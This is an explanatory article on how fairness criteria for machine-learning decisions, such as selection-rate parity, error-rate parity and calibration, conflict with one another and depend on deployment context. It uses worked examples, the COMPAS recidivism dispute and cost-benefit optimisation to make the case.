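# How fairness criteria for machine learning depend on where the system is used

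## What is a fairness criterion, and what is its context?

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether decisions based on computer predictions treat people justly. Most of the work concerns machine learning, in which a program derives a rule from past records instead of following one that a person wrote. The decisions matter to the people they affect, and concern loans, job interviews, extra medical care, release before trial and welfare checks. The question predates the technology. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020) point out in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* that specialists in educational testing have studied since the 1960s whether tests fairly predict success at school or work.

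A fairness criterion is a condition, stated in rates or probabilities, that a model or its decisions must meet to count as fair. The most common kind requires some rate to be the same across groups, such as women and men or Black and white defendants. Researchers have proposed dozens of these criteria, which *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, reduces to roughly three ideas. The context of a criterion is everything about the model's use that the formula leaves out, such as what happens to a person with a high score and whether that person can object.

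### From a record to a flag

A model learns from past cases to predict a recorded outcome, called the target variable, from facts about a person. The target variable is often a stand-in for what the institution wants to know. Courts care about crime, but their data record arrests, so a group that the police arrest more readily will look more criminal in the records. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, cites a widely used health-care model meant to find patients with high needs. The model used medical costs to measure need, and as a result fewer Black patients got the support they needed. Some outcomes are missing from the data. A court never learns whether a person it detained would have been re-arrested, and a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

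The model gives each new person a score, usually an estimated probability that the target outcome is true. The institution picks a threshold and flags the people who score above it, where flagging may mean detention, an investigation, an interview or an offer of help. The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a wrong flag and a missed case are equally bad, a threshold of one half minimises the total harm from mistakes, and if wrong flags are worse, the threshold should be higher.

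Once the outcome is known, every yes-or-no prediction falls into one of four categories. A true positive is a flagged person who has the target outcome, and a false positive is a flagged person who does not. A false negative is a person who has the target outcome but was not flagged, and a true negative is a person who does not have it and was not flagged. "Positive" refers to the target outcome even when that outcome is bad. In a model of loan default, for example, the positive cases are the people who fail to repay, and *Classification* warns that this usage often causes confusion. The base rate is the share of a group that has the target outcome.

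### One model, two groups

Suppose a hypothetical model classifies people in two groups of 1,000 each. Group A has 500 true cases and group B has 200. In each group, the model flags 80% of the true cases, and 80% of the people it flags are true cases.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases (base rate) | 500 (50%) | 200 (20%) |
| True positives | 400 | 160 |
| False negatives | 100 | 40 |
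| False positives | 100 | 40 |
| True negatives | 400 | 760 |

In the formulas, Y = 1 means that the target outcome is true, F = 1 means that the model flags the person, S is the score, and G is the group. P(F = 1 | G = A) is the probability that the model flags a person, given that the person is in group A.

Selection-rate parity, also called statistical or demographic parity, concerns flags alone. Does the institution flag the same share of each group?

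P(F = 1 | G = A) = P(F = 1 | G = B)

The model flags 500 people in A and 200 in B, or 50% and 20%, so it fails selection-rate parity. Because the formula leaves out Y, the recorded outcome, the criterion is attractive when Y is untrustworthy or when injustice produced the group difference in outcomes. But leaving out Y also makes it easy for a bad classifier to satisfy the criterion. De Raaij (2026), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, gives the example of a classifier that is right about everyone in one group and wrong about everyone in the other. If two of the four people in each group are qualified, it selects half of each group and so satisfies selection-rate parity.

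Error-rate parity, or equalised odds, requires that people with the same outcome have the same chance of being flagged, whatever their group. Both the true positive rate and the false positive rate must therefore be equal across groups.

P(F = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(F = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

P(F = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(F = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

The true positive rate is 80% in both A (400 of 500) and B (160 of 200). But the model wrongly flags 100 of the 500 people in A who are not true cases (20%), and only 40 of 800 in B (5%). It therefore fails error-rate parity but meets the weaker criterion of equal true positive rates, called equal opportunity. Mitchell and colleagues associate error rates with the viewpoint of the people being assessed. A defendant who would not have been re-arrested wants the same chance of release as any other such defendant.

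The decision-maker knows whether the system has flagged a person but does not yet know the outcome. Predictive parity fits that position because it requires a flag to be equally likely to be right in each group.

P(Y = 1 | F = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | F = 1, G = B)

Here the answer is yes, since 400 of 500 flags and 160 of 200 flags are correct. (A stricter version makes the same demand of the people without a flag, and there the model fails: 20% of the unflagged in A are true cases, against 5% in B.)

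Calibration applies to the score, before anyone sets a threshold. It requires that people with a given score have the outcome at the same rate in each group, and that this rate match the probability given by the score.

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B) = s, for every score s

The table cannot show whether the model is calibrated, because its counts record only flags. Suppose the model gives just three scores, 80%, 40% and 0, and the threshold is 50%. In group A, 500 people score 80%, 250 score 40% and 250 score 0; in group B the numbers are 200, 100 and 700. If 40% of the middle band in each group turn out to be true cases, and none of the bottom band do, these scores reproduce the table exactly and the model is calibrated. Manish Raghavan, in *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, describes calibration in terms of honesty: a predicted risk of 15% must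 not mean 17% for white defendants and 13% for Black ones. Calibration concerns everyone with a given score taken together and guarantees nothing about any one of them. Models also tend to be calibrated without special effort. *Classification* describes an ordinary model, trained to predict income from US census data for three states, whose scores were close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes.

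The last measure, the false positive share, counts wrong flags against the whole group. How much of the group does the institution wrongly flag?

P(F = 1 and Y = 0 | G = A) = P(F = 1 and Y = 0 | G = B)

That gives 100 of 1,000 in A (10%) and 40 of 1,000 in B (4%), so this criterion fails too. The false positive share equals the false positive rate multiplied by the proportion of the group who are not true cases (0.20 × 0.50 in A and 0.05 × 0.80 in B). The two measures can therefore rank groups differently, because a group with very few such people may have a high false positive rate but a small false positive share.

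So one model, with one set of flags, passes calibration, predictive parity and equal opportunity, and fails selection-rate parity, error-rate parity and equality of false positive share. Criteria also conflicted in the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores US defendants on their likelihood of re-arrest. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that 44.9% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend had received a higher-risk label, against 23.5% of the white ones. Northpointe, the developer, replied that among defendants with that label, about the same proportion of each group were re-arrested. Both sides had calculated correctly but used different criteria. Later theorems showed that such conflicts are unavoidable when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect.

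A model can also go from passing a fairness criterion to failing it without any change to its code. If the institution in the example lowers its threshold to 30%, so that it flags the middle band too, the false positive rates rise from 20% and 5% to 50% and 12.5%, and the gap between the groups more than doubles. A change in the population can also matter, even if the threshold stays the same. If the base rate in group B doubles to 40% and the model's error rates there don't change, B now has 320 true flags and 30 false ones, so about 91% of its flags are correct and it no longer has predictive parity with A. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) gives the general rule for cases where base rates change but the model's behaviour given the true outcome does not. Error-rate parity still holds because its formula conditions on that outcome, whereas selection-rate parity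 and predictive parity depend on the base rate and can change.

### What the context includes

The threshold and the population are two parts of what researchers call the deployment context. Another is the action that follows a flag, which determines which group is worse off. If a flag in the example means a job offer, B is worse off, because its members get offers 40% as often as members of A. If it means a fraud investigation, A is worse off, because half its members avoid one, compared with 80% of B. The range of available actions matters too. A court that can only release, set bail or detain will use a risk score to choose among those three, while a court that can also send text-message reminders of hearings or pay for transport may use the same score to decide who gets a reminder. Mitchell and colleagues observe that a criterion can show that decisions are evenly distributed, but not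 whether any of the available actions was acceptable.

The context also includes the purpose of the action and how the population was selected. A bank may lend to maximise profit, whereas a court may want to detain fewer people while protecting public safety. Equal error rates will not make a purpose acceptable to someone who rejects it. Pretrial models score people whom the police chose to arrest, so a model could meet every criterion among arrested people without correcting any unfairness in who gets arrested.

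Staff interpret the score and make the decision. COMPAS gives a judge a score from 1 to 10, and the judge decides on release, so the court's false positive rate depends on how judges read the score as well as on the score itself. Resources also limit decisions. Baumann worked with Allegheny County in Pennsylvania on a model that helps the county direct rental assistance to tenants at risk of eviction. In a programme like that, the budget may determine how many people get help, and therefore where the threshold falls.

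Appeals matter because every model makes mistakes. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) gives the example of the Netherlands, where officials used an automated system to help accuse people of welfare fraud. Such accusations are often based on flawed data and leave the accused no way to appeal. The Dutch scandal led the prime minister and cabinet to resign in 2021. Two systems with the same false positive rate do very different damage if only one lets people correct an error within a week.

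Law shapes the context by naming the protected groups and limiting what a model may take into account. In the United States, for example, a bankruptcy drops off a credit report after seven or ten years, depending on its type. American discrimination law also distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, such as rejecting applicants because of their race. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking practice burdens a protected group without adequate justification. Education Next's *The End of Disparate Impact?* traces the disparate impact doctrine to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 Supreme Court case about an employer's hiring criteria.

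Some technical papers use "disparate impact" to mean unequal selection rates, leaving out whether the disparity is justified. That depends on the institution using the system. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, describes the legal question for any screening tool as whether it measures what the job requires. Nobody can determine that from selection rates alone.

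Federal enforcement of the doctrine is weakening. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability from its rules for programmes that receive federal money (Hontos, Sullivan and Gillespie, 2025), and other agencies followed. The law firm Ogletree stresses that an executive-branch legal opinion on the subject does not change Title VII, the employment statute.

### Where to look for fairness

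Researchers disagree about how much of this context belongs in a judgement of fairness. One school treats fairness as a condition the model must meet. The developer chooses a criterion, then looks for the most accurate model that satisfies it, and anyone with the data can check the result. Supporters accept that choosing the criterion takes moral judgement. Baumann says the choice reflects a view about which inequalities are acceptable in a given setting. De Raaij regards the lack of an agreed definition as a practical obstacle because it leaves practitioners unsure what to build and slows the use of fairness-aware systems.

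The other school holds that fairness is a quality of the institution using the model, and that the error rates are at most a sign of it. Narayanan, a co-author of the textbook that sets out the criteria, now argues that the statistical properties of algorithms have "at best a nebulous relationship with real-world outcomes for people". He considers a version of COMPAS with no racial gap. It would still lead courts to detain people for crimes they have not committed, and he thinks whether that is just remains an open question that error rates cannot answer.

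## How does fairness become a constrained optimisation problem?

Training a model ordinarily means searching for the one that makes the fewest, or the least costly, mistakes on past records. Researchers who treat fairness as a condition on the model keep that aim and add a limit on the gap between groups. With selection-rate parity as the criterion, the problem is:

minimise E[loss(F, Y)]

subject to |P(F = 1 | G = A) − P(F = 1 | G = B)| ≤ ε

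The first line is the expected loss, which is the model's average penalty per decision. If a wrong flag and a missed case each carry a penalty of 1 and a correct decision carries none, the expected loss is the error rate. The second line caps the difference in selection rates at a tolerance, ε. A tolerance of 0 requires exact equality, and 0.05 allows a gap of five percentage points. A developer who prefers another criterion changes only the second line. Error-rate parity, for example, needs one limit on the difference in false positive rates and another on the difference in true positive rates.

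Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, treat a family of fairness criteria as constraints on an optimisation problem. They allow some slack in the constraints because rates measured on a sample differ by chance from the true ones. They also cite a US hiring guideline that sets its tolerance as a ratio, under which every group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's.

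The limit usually increases errors. For example, the earlier hypothetical model gives scores of 80%, 40% and 0 and flags everyone who scores 80%. It flags 50% of group A and 20% of group B, and it is wrong about 280 of the 2,000 people (14%). If the selection rates must be exactly equal, flagging 30% of each group produces the fewest errors. In B, the institution also flags the 100 people who score 40%. In A, it flags only 300 of the 500 who score 80%, and has to pick them at random because they all have the same score. Errors rise to 420 (21%), and the number of true cases found in A falls from 400 to 240.

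### Data, training or outputs

A developer can impose the fairness constraint on the training data, during training, or on the outputs of a finished model. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022) divide the methods this way in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart’s Law?*, as does *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026).

Developers can change the training data by reweighting or relabelling it. Reweighting makes some records count for more than others until group and outcome are no longer correlated. In relabelling, the developer trains a model, changes the recorded outcomes of people close to the threshold until the disparity disappears, and trains again. Neither method changes the learning algorithm, but a model trained on the changed data can still treat the groups differently. Other methods apply the fairness constraint while the model is being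 fitted, though many of them suit only one type of model. Methods that adjust the outputs work on any finished model, but they require each person's group at the moment of decision, which the institution may not know.

### Changing the training

The reductions approach of Agarwal and colleagues reduces the constrained problem to a series of ordinary training runs. It works with any type of model, provided the training software can accept a different penalty for each possible decision on each record.

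1. Set a penalty for each way of breaking the limit: one for flagging too much of A, another for flagging too little of it.
2. Convert the penalties into costs on individual records, and train a model. When the penalty for flagging too much of A is the larger one, flagging anybody in A costs a little extra and flagging anybody in B costs a little less.
3. Measure the gap that the new model leaves, raise the penalty on whichever limit it breaks, and train again.
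4. Keep every model. Stop when neither a better model nor a different set of penalties would change the result, averaged over all rounds, by more than a small preset amount.

Agarwal and colleagues describe this as a game in which one player picks models to lower the sum of prediction error and fairness penalties, and the other picks the penalties to raise it. The procedure stops near the equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing its choice.

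The result is a randomised classifier, which picks one of the stored models at random for each new person and uses its answer. The two-group example shows why randomness is needed. If the model may use group as an input, the right penalty adds 0.6 to the loss for flagging a member of A and subtracts 0.6 from the loss for flagging a member of B. Someone in A who scores 80% has a 20% chance of being wrongly flagged, so the expected loss from flagging them is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. The expected loss from leaving them unflagged is also 0.8. Models trained with this penalty may therefore flag A's top scorers or not, and a mixture in which 60% of the models flag them produces the required 300 flags.

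The method guarantees that the error rate approaches the lowest that the limit allows as records accumulate. It also bounds how far the gap in the wider population can exceed the tolerance, and this bound typically shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of records from each group. The guarantee is therefore about ten times looser for a group with 100 records than for one with 10,000, which is a drawback because the constraint is often meant to protect small minorities.

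Agarwal and colleagues tested the reductions approach on four data sets, covering incomes, re-arrest, American bar exams and Dutch occupations. Almost every technique they tried cut the disparity substantially with little loss of accuracy, though the Dutch data were the main exception. Reweighting often left a sizeable disparity. Adjusting the outputs removed it almost entirely but sometimes reduced accuracy more than the reductions approach did.

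The method does not cover calibration or predictive parity. It compares fixed sets of people, such as everyone in group A who was not re-arrested, whereas predictive parity compares the people the model has flagged, and that set changes whenever the model changes.

### Changing the outputs

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, leave the model as it is and choose a separate threshold for each group. They plot an ROC curve for each group, which shows the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. To satisfy equal opportunity, the institution finds the pairs of thresholds that give both groups the same true positive rate and chooses the pair with the lowest expected loss.

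Error-rate parity is harder, because both groups must be at the same point on the plot and their curves may not cross at a useful one. Hardt and colleagues solve this with two thresholds per group. The institution always flags people above the upper threshold, never flags people below the lower one, and flags people in between at random with a set probability. Randomising lets a group reach points below its own curve, but never above it. The best point available to both groups therefore lies on the lower curve, which belongs to the group whose outcomes the score predicts less well.

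In the two-group example, group A has a false positive rate of 20% and a true positive rate of 80%. Group B has the same true positive rate but a false positive rate of 5%. If both kinds of mistake count equally, the way to equalise the rates with the fewest mistakes is to leave A's decisions unchanged and make B's worse by flagging some of its members at random. Wrong flags in B rise from 40 to 160, and nobody in A gains anything. Weerts and colleagues connect this method to the levelling-down objection in philosophy, that one can always achieve equality by making the better-off worse off.

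Hardt and colleagues argue that if poor predictions about one group reduce an institution's profit, the institution has an incentive to collect better data on that group. They recommend adjusting the outputs only when the institution can no longer improve its data or inputs.

They also estimated how much profit a lender would lose by meeting each fairness criterion, using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. Their hypothetical lender breaks even on people with an 82% chance of keeping up their payments. The target outcome here is repayment, so a flag means a loan. A single threshold for all races kept 99.3% of the maximum profit, but Black applicants who would have repaid were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian ones. Equal opportunity kept 92.8%, error-rate parity 80.2% and selection-rate parity 69.8%.

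Later work confirms that, given the best possible scores, group-specific thresholds are optimal for most of these criteria. For predictive parity, however, the best rule may also need an upper threshold, above which the institution stops flagging, according to *Fairness vs Performance* (2026). By passing over one group's highest scorers, the institution can lower that group's share of correct flags to match another's, though few people would consider this fair.

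### Why the criteria collide

A short piece of algebra explains why no choice of threshold satisfies everyone. Let p be a group's base rate, and let TPR and FPR be its true and false positive rates. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are correct, which is the quantity that predictive parity makes equal. In a group of N people:

true positives = TPR × p × N

false positives = FPR × (1 − p) × N

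PPV is true positives divided by all flags, so there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for every true positive. Multiplying the first line by that ratio must give the second line, and dividing by (1 − p) × N leaves:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

A group's false positive rate is the product of three factors: the ratio of true cases to non-cases, the ratio of wrong flags to correct flags, and the share of true cases that the model finds. The first depends on the group's base rate, the second on the model's positive predictive value (PPV), and the third is its true positive rate (TPR). If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ.

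In the example, 80% of flags are correct in both groups, so there is one wrong flag for every four correct ones. The first factor is 1 in A and 0.25 in B. A's false positive rate is therefore a quarter of its true positive rate, and B's is a sixteenth, which gives the 20% and 5% already seen. To bring A down to 5% while keeping predictive parity, the institution must lower A's true positive rate to 20%. It would then find 100 of A's 500 true cases, while still finding 80% of B's. It can't raise B to 20% instead, because B's false positive rate would be only 6.25% even if the institution found every true case in B.

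Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this identity to prove that when base rates differ, a rule that satisfies predictive parity cannot also have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates (1 − TPR) across groups. The algebra allows exceptions for a rule that never flags anyone wrongly, even if it misses some true cases, and for a rule whose flags are all wrong.

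Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a parallel theorem about scores, with no threshold involved. They consider three conditions:

- calibration within each group;
- the same average score, in both groups, for people who are true cases;
- the same average score, in both groups, for people who are not.

All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or the available data allow perfect prediction.

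In their proof, y is the average score of true cases, x is the average score of everyone else, and both are assumed to be the same in the two groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p, so in each group (1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to x = (1 − y) × p/(1 − p). If p differs between the groups, the same x and y can satisfy both groups' equations only when y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction. In the two-group example, the scores are calibrated and true cases average 72% in each group, so the averages for everyone else must differ. They are 28% in A and 7% in B.

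The theorem applies whether the scores come from a judge or a computer. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that nearly meeting all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites proofs that, when base rates differ, any two of selection-rate parity, error-rate parity and calibration conflict. There are degenerate exceptions here too, such as a lottery, which has equal selection rates and equal error rates.

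These results rule out having everything at once. They don't imply that every gain on one criterion costs something on another. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, show how the gaps add up for any score that is calibrated over the population as a whole:

weighted sum of the gaps = mean squared error × [P(G = A | Y = 1) − P(G = A | Y = 0)]

The left side adds the violations of Kleinberg and colleagues' three conditions. On the right, the mean squared error measures how far the scores are from the true outcomes, and the bracket measures how much more common A is among true cases than among other people. In the example, the error is 0.098 and the bracket is about 0.33, which multiply to give a total violation of roughly 0.032. All of this violation comes from the gap between 28% and 7%. A model that halved the error and kept the other two gaps at zero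 would also halve this gap.

Better prediction shrinks the total unfairness across the criteria, whereas an adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged can only move unfairness from one criterion to another. When Elzayn and Goldin tried standard fairness methods on the COMPAS data, those that reduced one gap tended to widen another, and the total grew because accuracy fell. However, the total takes the direction of each gap into account, so a gap against group A can cancel a gap against group B, and the total can be small even when both gaps are large.

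The theorems also treat base rates as fixed. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, study rules that people can respond to, for instance by complying with a regulation to avoid a fine. An institution could then adjust the consequences of a flag until both groups behave alike, which would equalise the base rates and remove the conflict. However, the same flag may have to carry a heavier penalty for one group than for the other.

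### The COMPAS dispute

Much of this mathematics grew out of one public argument over COMPAS, an algorithm that predicts recidivism. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016), Larson, Mattu and colleagues at ProPublica compared the scores of more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with what happened over the next two years. The scores draw on 137 questions, which defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. ProPublica reported that Northpointe, the developer, did not disclose how it calculated the scores.

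The tool was about equally accurate for Black and white defendants overall, but it more often overestimated the risk of Black defendants and underestimated that of white defendants. The false positive rate was 44.9% for Black defendants and 23.5% for white defendants, and Black defendants who did reoffend were only about half as likely as white ones to have received a low-risk label. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

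Northpointe defended its scores by arguing that they satisfied predictive parity, and other critics of ProPublica's analysis added that the scores were calibrated. Chouldechova checked both claims on 6,150 of the defendants. The scores were roughly calibrated, and they satisfied predictive parity at ProPublica's cut-off and every higher one. Error rates were unequal across the range of cut-offs. Some critics had objected that ProPublica's cut-off, a score of 4, was too low and that 7 would be fairer, but a significant gap in error rates remained at 7.

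The base rates in Chouldechova's data were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones. With these rates, the identity implies that the false positive rate for Black defendants would be about 1.6 times that for white defendants, even if PPV and true positive rates were equal. ProPublica's figures give a ratio of 1.9. The tool also flagged a larger share of reoffenders among Black defendants than among white ones, which raises the ratio further. These base rates deserve some caution because Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, reported an important flaw in the two-year data that many later studies reused.

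The gap in false positive rates could still cause harm, even though it was mathematically unavoidable for a tool with predictive parity. Chouldechova considers a simple policy in which a high-risk label brings a longer penalty. Among defendants who would not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between Black and white defendants is then the extra penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. On ProPublica's figures, if the label added a year, Black defendants in this group would serve about two and a half months more on average than white defendants.

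### What a written constraint can do

The dispute also shows that outsiders can check whether a system meets a fairness criterion. ProPublica could test COMPAS without seeing its formula, because the criteria require only each person's group, score and eventual outcome. If an institution specifies a criterion, a list of groups and a tolerance, outsiders can check its model in the same way. A regulator or purchaser can then reject a model that exceeds the tolerance, which is difficult to do when the institution has made only a general commitment to treat people fairly. As with the credit scores, the institution can also work out what it would lose by meeting each constraint before it commits to one.

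A model can satisfy a fairness constraint and still serve one group badly. Weerts and colleagues invoke Goodhart's law, which holds that measures tend to become less useful once people aim at them. Unequal error rates may indicate that a model serves one group badly, but flagging members of the other group at random equalises the rates without improving how the model serves the first. Keswani and Celis, in *Algorithmic Fairness From the Perspective of Legal Anti-discrimination Principles*, similarly warn that a badly chosen measure or tolerance can leave a marginalised group worse off even though the model satisfies the constraint.

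The theorems do not help in choosing between the criteria. Weerts and colleagues compare the criteria by their assumptions about who deserves what. Selection-rate parity assumes that the groups are equally deserving on average, whatever their recorded outcomes, while error-rate parity assumes that people with the same outcome are equally deserving. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that the right trade-off depends on what the decision is for. The optimisation also takes the target variable as given, along with any bias in the records.

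Even a complete set of scores, groups and outcomes may not reveal whether a model is discriminating. Hardt and colleagues show this with two cases. In one, the score combines a person's financial record with group membership, or with a stand-in such as the language spoken at home. In the other, the score is the person's income, which differs between the groups and directly determines who repays. Most people would object more to the first score than to the second, but the two cases produce identical statistics for group, score and outcome, so every criterion computed from those statistics gives the same result for both. Telling them apart requires knowing what the inputs mean and how they affect repayment. Hardt and colleagues therefore offer their criterion as a way to find possible problems, and think that resolving them takes substantial investigation of the domain.

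## Can the optimisation take the context into account?

Some supporters of optimisation agree that parity criteria ignore too much of the context. They propose dropping the parity condition and putting the context into the objective, by specifying the benefits and harms of each decision. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) argue in detail that designers should choose a policy for its consequences, and that the usual fairness criteria can harm the groups their supporters want to protect.

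### A threshold from costs and benefits

Suppose an institution must decide whether to act on a person, for example by detaining them or offering them help. Let p be the probability that the target outcome is true for that person. Let b be the gain from acting if it is true, and c the loss from acting if it is false, both compared with doing nothing. The expected gain from acting is:

p × b − (1 − p) × c

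The institution should act when this is above zero, which happens when:

p > c/(b + c)

The threshold therefore depends on the action. Suppose the harm of detaining a defendant who would not have committed a crime is nine times the benefit of detaining one who would have. Then c = 9 and b = 1, and a court should detain only people whose risk is above 0.9. Now suppose a school offers tutoring to pupils at risk of failing. Tutoring a pupil who would have passed anyway wastes a little time (c = 1), and the benefit of tutoring one who would have failed is four times as large as that harm (b = 4), so the threshold is 0.2.

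If the court and the school each had a model with the scores from the two-group example (80%, 40% and 0), the court would detain nobody. The school would tutor everyone who scored 80% or 40%, which is 750 people in group A and 300 in group B. The school's false positive rates would be as unequal as those at the 30% threshold earlier, but here a false positive is only a pupil who gets help they didn't need.

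Medical screening follows the same rule. A diabetes test takes time and causes discomfort whatever the result, so b is the benefit of early treatment minus the burden of the test. The threshold then simplifies to the burden of the test divided by the benefit of treatment. If the benefit is 50 times the burden, doctors should screen anyone with a risk above 2%.

### How parity can leave both groups worse off

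Suppose the school keeps its 1,050 places but must tutor the same share of each group, 52.5%. In group A, 225 pupils who score 40% lose their places. In group B, 225 pupils who score 0 get tutoring that cannot help them. A pupil who scores 40% gains 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 1 = 1 unit from tutoring on average, and a pupil who scores 0 loses 1 unit. Each group therefore loses 225 units, and no pupil is better off.

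Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues found the same pattern in health data on about 15,000 American adults. Diabetes is more common among Asian Americans (11%) than among white Americans (9%). If doctors screen everyone with a risk of at least 1.5%, they screen 81% of the Asian group and 69% of the white group, with false positive rates of 79% and 67%. To screen 75% of each group, they would have to raise the threshold to 2.2% for Asian patients and lower it to 1% for white patients. Some Asian patients at fairly high risk would then miss a worthwhile test, and some white patients would be tested when their risk was too low to justify it.

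The rates differ even though every patient faces the same standard, because risk is spread differently within the two groups. Selection rates and error rates count everyone above the threshold, including people far above it, but only doctors' treatment of people close to the threshold reveals the standard. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues prove that for almost every set of risk distributions, no policy that maximises total benefit has equal selection rates or equal false positive rates. Unlike the impossibility theorems, this result doesn't require different base rates.

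The argument requires strong assumptions: everyone agrees on b and c, there is room for everyone who qualifies, and treating one person does not affect anyone else. To conclude that parity harms each group, one must also assume that the same person bears the burden and gets the benefit. This is true of a diabetes test but not of detention, where the defendant loses their liberty and other people get the safety.

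The risk estimates must also be accurate for each group, which may require a model to use race or sex as an input. Asian patients have diabetes more often than white patients of the same age and body mass index. A model without race therefore gives the same score of 1.5% to white patients whose real risk is about 1% and to Asian patients whose real risk is about 3%. COMPAS has a similar problem with sex, since about 55% of women with a score of 7 reoffend, compared with 65% of men. The law sometimes forbids using race or sex this way, and Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues accept that race-specific scores could also encourage false beliefs about inherent differences between races.

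### When the gains go to someone else

*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) applies this approach to detention before trial. The objective is the number of violent crimes prevented minus c times the number of people detained, where c is the harm of one detention, measured in crimes prevented. This harm counts against every detention, whether right or wrong. The best rule is to detain anyone whose risk is at least c, whatever their race. Requiring selection-rate parity or equal false positive rates generally means setting a separate threshold for each race.

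"Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness" estimates the effect of replacing a single risk threshold with rules that equalise rates across racial groups, using records of 3,377 defendants in Broward County and a risk model trained for the study. Every rule detained 30% of defendants. Under selection-rate parity, 17% of the detainees were people whom the single threshold would have released, and violent crime by released defendants was an estimated 9% higher. With equal false positive rates, the figures were 14% and 7%. But the single threshold detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white ones, and among people with no later arrest for a violent crime, it detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white ones. So parity reduced public safety here, but it did not leave everyone worse off, because the single threshold put much more of the burden of detention on Black defendants.

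When places are limited, a fairness criterion also changes who gets them. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues examine a hospital programme that gives extra care to patients with complex needs, using synthetic data that closely match real records. About 1,000 of nearly 50,000 patients can enrol. Enrolling the patients most likely to have high medical costs gives places to 205 Black patients and reaches 758 people who do have high costs. Requiring equal false negative rates reduces those numbers to 113 and 747. Black enrolment falls because Black patients have high costs more often, so the unconstrained rule already misses a smaller share of those who do. Among women aged 25 to 34, however, the unconstrained rule misses a larger share of high-cost Black patients, and the same criterion increases Black enrolment.

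They recommend comparing the available policies directly and discarding any that another policy beats on every goal. The remaining policies form the Pareto frontier. In a simulation of college admissions, where the goals were academic preparation and diversity, all five fairness criteria they tested led to policies that another policy beat on both. When places are limited, though, policies that meet simpler conditions such as selection-rate parity sometimes lie on the frontier. The claim that parity hurts everyone is therefore much better supported for a diabetes test than for a programme with a waiting list.

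A single threshold can also be wrong when a decision has wide effects. In an earlier version of the paper, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) give the example of a bank whose lending standards affect how wealth is distributed in the long run. Different standards for different groups might then do more good than a single standard.

### Asking people what they want

One can also put equality itself into the objective, as something worth paying for. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Fair*, design a hypothetical programme of free rides to court for clients of the public defender in Santa Clara County, California. People who miss a court date risk arrest and weeks or months in jail. The programme could offer rides wherever a dollar does most to increase attendance, but this favours people who live near the courthouse, and the county's Vietnamese residents tend to live farther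 away. With a budget of $80,000, the programme would spend $7.40 per white client and $5.38 per Vietnamese client. (The calculation assumes that everyone who gets a ride attends.)

Their objective therefore has two parts:

value of the outcomes − λ × gaps in spending between groups

The first part of the objective can include the value of attendance, the value of the ride itself and the greater importance of both for people who often encounter the police. The second part adds up how far each group's spending per person is from the overall average. λ sets how much value the policymaker would give up to narrow those gaps. At zero, only the outcomes matter, and a very large λ forces spending per person to be equal across groups. An ordinary optimisation program can then find the best policy within the budget.

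Chohlas-Wood and colleagues surveyed 136 Americans about a place with equal numbers of Black and white residents, where the Black residents live farther from the court. Most respondents would accept fewer court appearances to give Black clients more rides. On average, Democrats and Republicans both gave about half the rides to Black clients, but opinions varied widely within each party. A policy that maximises attendance or one that requires exact parity would therefore not match what many respondents wanted. But the county can't tell from the survey which respondent's λ it should use.

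The programme would also have to learn how much rides help. In simulations with a budget of $5 per person, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues used algorithms that adjust who gets help as results come in. With one of these algorithms, spending on Vietnamese clients was $3.36 below the average when λ was zero, and $2.21 below when λ was set to reflect a mild preference for equality.

### What happens after the decision

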